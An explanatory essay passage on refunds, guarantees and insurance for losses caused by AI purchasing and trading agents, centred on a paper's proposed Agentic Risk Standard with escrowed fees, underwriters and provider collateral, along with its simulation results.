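A refund reduces the owner's loss after a failure, much as a limit does beforehand, but someone has to pay for it. Suppose a guarantee covers all but $200 of any loss from the $2,000 account. With one failure in 200 purchases, the owner's expected loss falls from $10 to $1 a purchase, as it did with the $200 limit, but the guarantor should expect to pay out $9 a purchase. If the guarantor charges the owner a $9 premium, the owner's total expected cost is $10 again, and an agent that saves $3 a purchase still isn't worth using.

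Such a guarantee would protect someone who couldn't afford to lose $2,000. It could also reduce mistakes if the agent's provider paid for it, because the provider would then save money by preventing them. Robinhood's terms instead leave the losses with the customer.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a system for sharing these costs. It treats the agent's fee separately from the money the agent handles. The fee stays in a neutral account until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job, and goes back to the user if the agent has failed. To cover the money the agent handles, the user can pay a premium to an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk. The underwriter may require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if the agent fails.

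In their example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The user and the provider sign an agreement that states the amount, the deadline and a $2 fee. The underwriter asks for a 20-cent premium and $1 of collateral. If the provider refuses to put up the collateral, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover. The bank's receipt later serves as evidence of what the agent did. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays the loss up to an agreed maximum.

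The premium could help users calibrate their trust. Hua and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the estimated chance of failure by the money that collateral doesn't cover, then adding a markup. By that rule, a premium of 20 cents on the remaining $9 implies a failure rate of about 2.2% if there is no markup. An underwriter loses money if it underestimates this rate, so it has a reason to be accurate that an agent reporting its own confidence may lack.

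An underwriter can still misjudge risk. The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs in which agents failed 15% of the time on average and users bought cover when it seemed worth the price. When the underwriter estimated risk accurately and charged no markup, users bought cover for about 45% of jobs, but the underwriter ended slightly in debt. When it missed the risk entirely, cover looked cheap and users bought it for 82% of jobs, while the underwriter's losses grew nearly fiftyfold. A low premium could therefore mean that the agent is safe or that the underwriter will soon be unable to pay.

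In the simulation, cover priced accurately and without a markup reduced users' losses by 61%. That figure leaves out the premiums users paid, so it overstates their benefit. When the underwriter doubled its premiums to cover costs and profit, the reduction fell to 24%. The researchers chose the failure rates and behaviour rules themselves, and they present the simulation as a test of the mechanism, not a forecast. Some work for agent-payment companies, which would benefit from demand for such a system.

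Guarantees are easiest to write for tasks with a clear right answer. An evaluator can tell from a receipt whether the agent changed $10 by the deadline, but not whether it found the best opportunities in semiconductors. A guarantee against every trading loss would also encourage owners to take excessive risks, since they would keep the gains while someone else bore the losses.

A provider can separate the cost of an agent's error from a market loss by comparing the actual result with what the correct order would have produced. Suppose the owner asked for $200 of a stock, the agent bought $2,000 of it, and the price fell by 5%. The owner lost $100 but would have lost $10 anyway, so the fair refund is $90. If the price had risen by 5%, the same mistake would have earned the owner an extra $90, and the owner might never have reported it. A provider that counts only refund claims would therefore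 underestimate how often its agent misreads orders.

Settling such a claim requires a record of what the owner authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Hua and colleagues use as an example, lets users approve the conditions for a purchase in advance if they won't be present for it. The approval is then evidence of whether the agent stayed within its authority. The protocol doesn't provide for refunds, so the proposed standard would apply once the user had given permission.

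Refunds also change how much an owner should check. In the earlier example, a $2 check was worthwhile because an unchecked payment had an expected loss of $2.50. A 90% refund for every mistake would cut that loss to 25 cents, so checking would no longer be worthwhile. But an owner who has to claim the refund must first notice the mistake. If they notice 30% of mistakes, they would recover only 27% of their losses. The guarantee therefore works as promised only if the provider looks for the mistakes itself.
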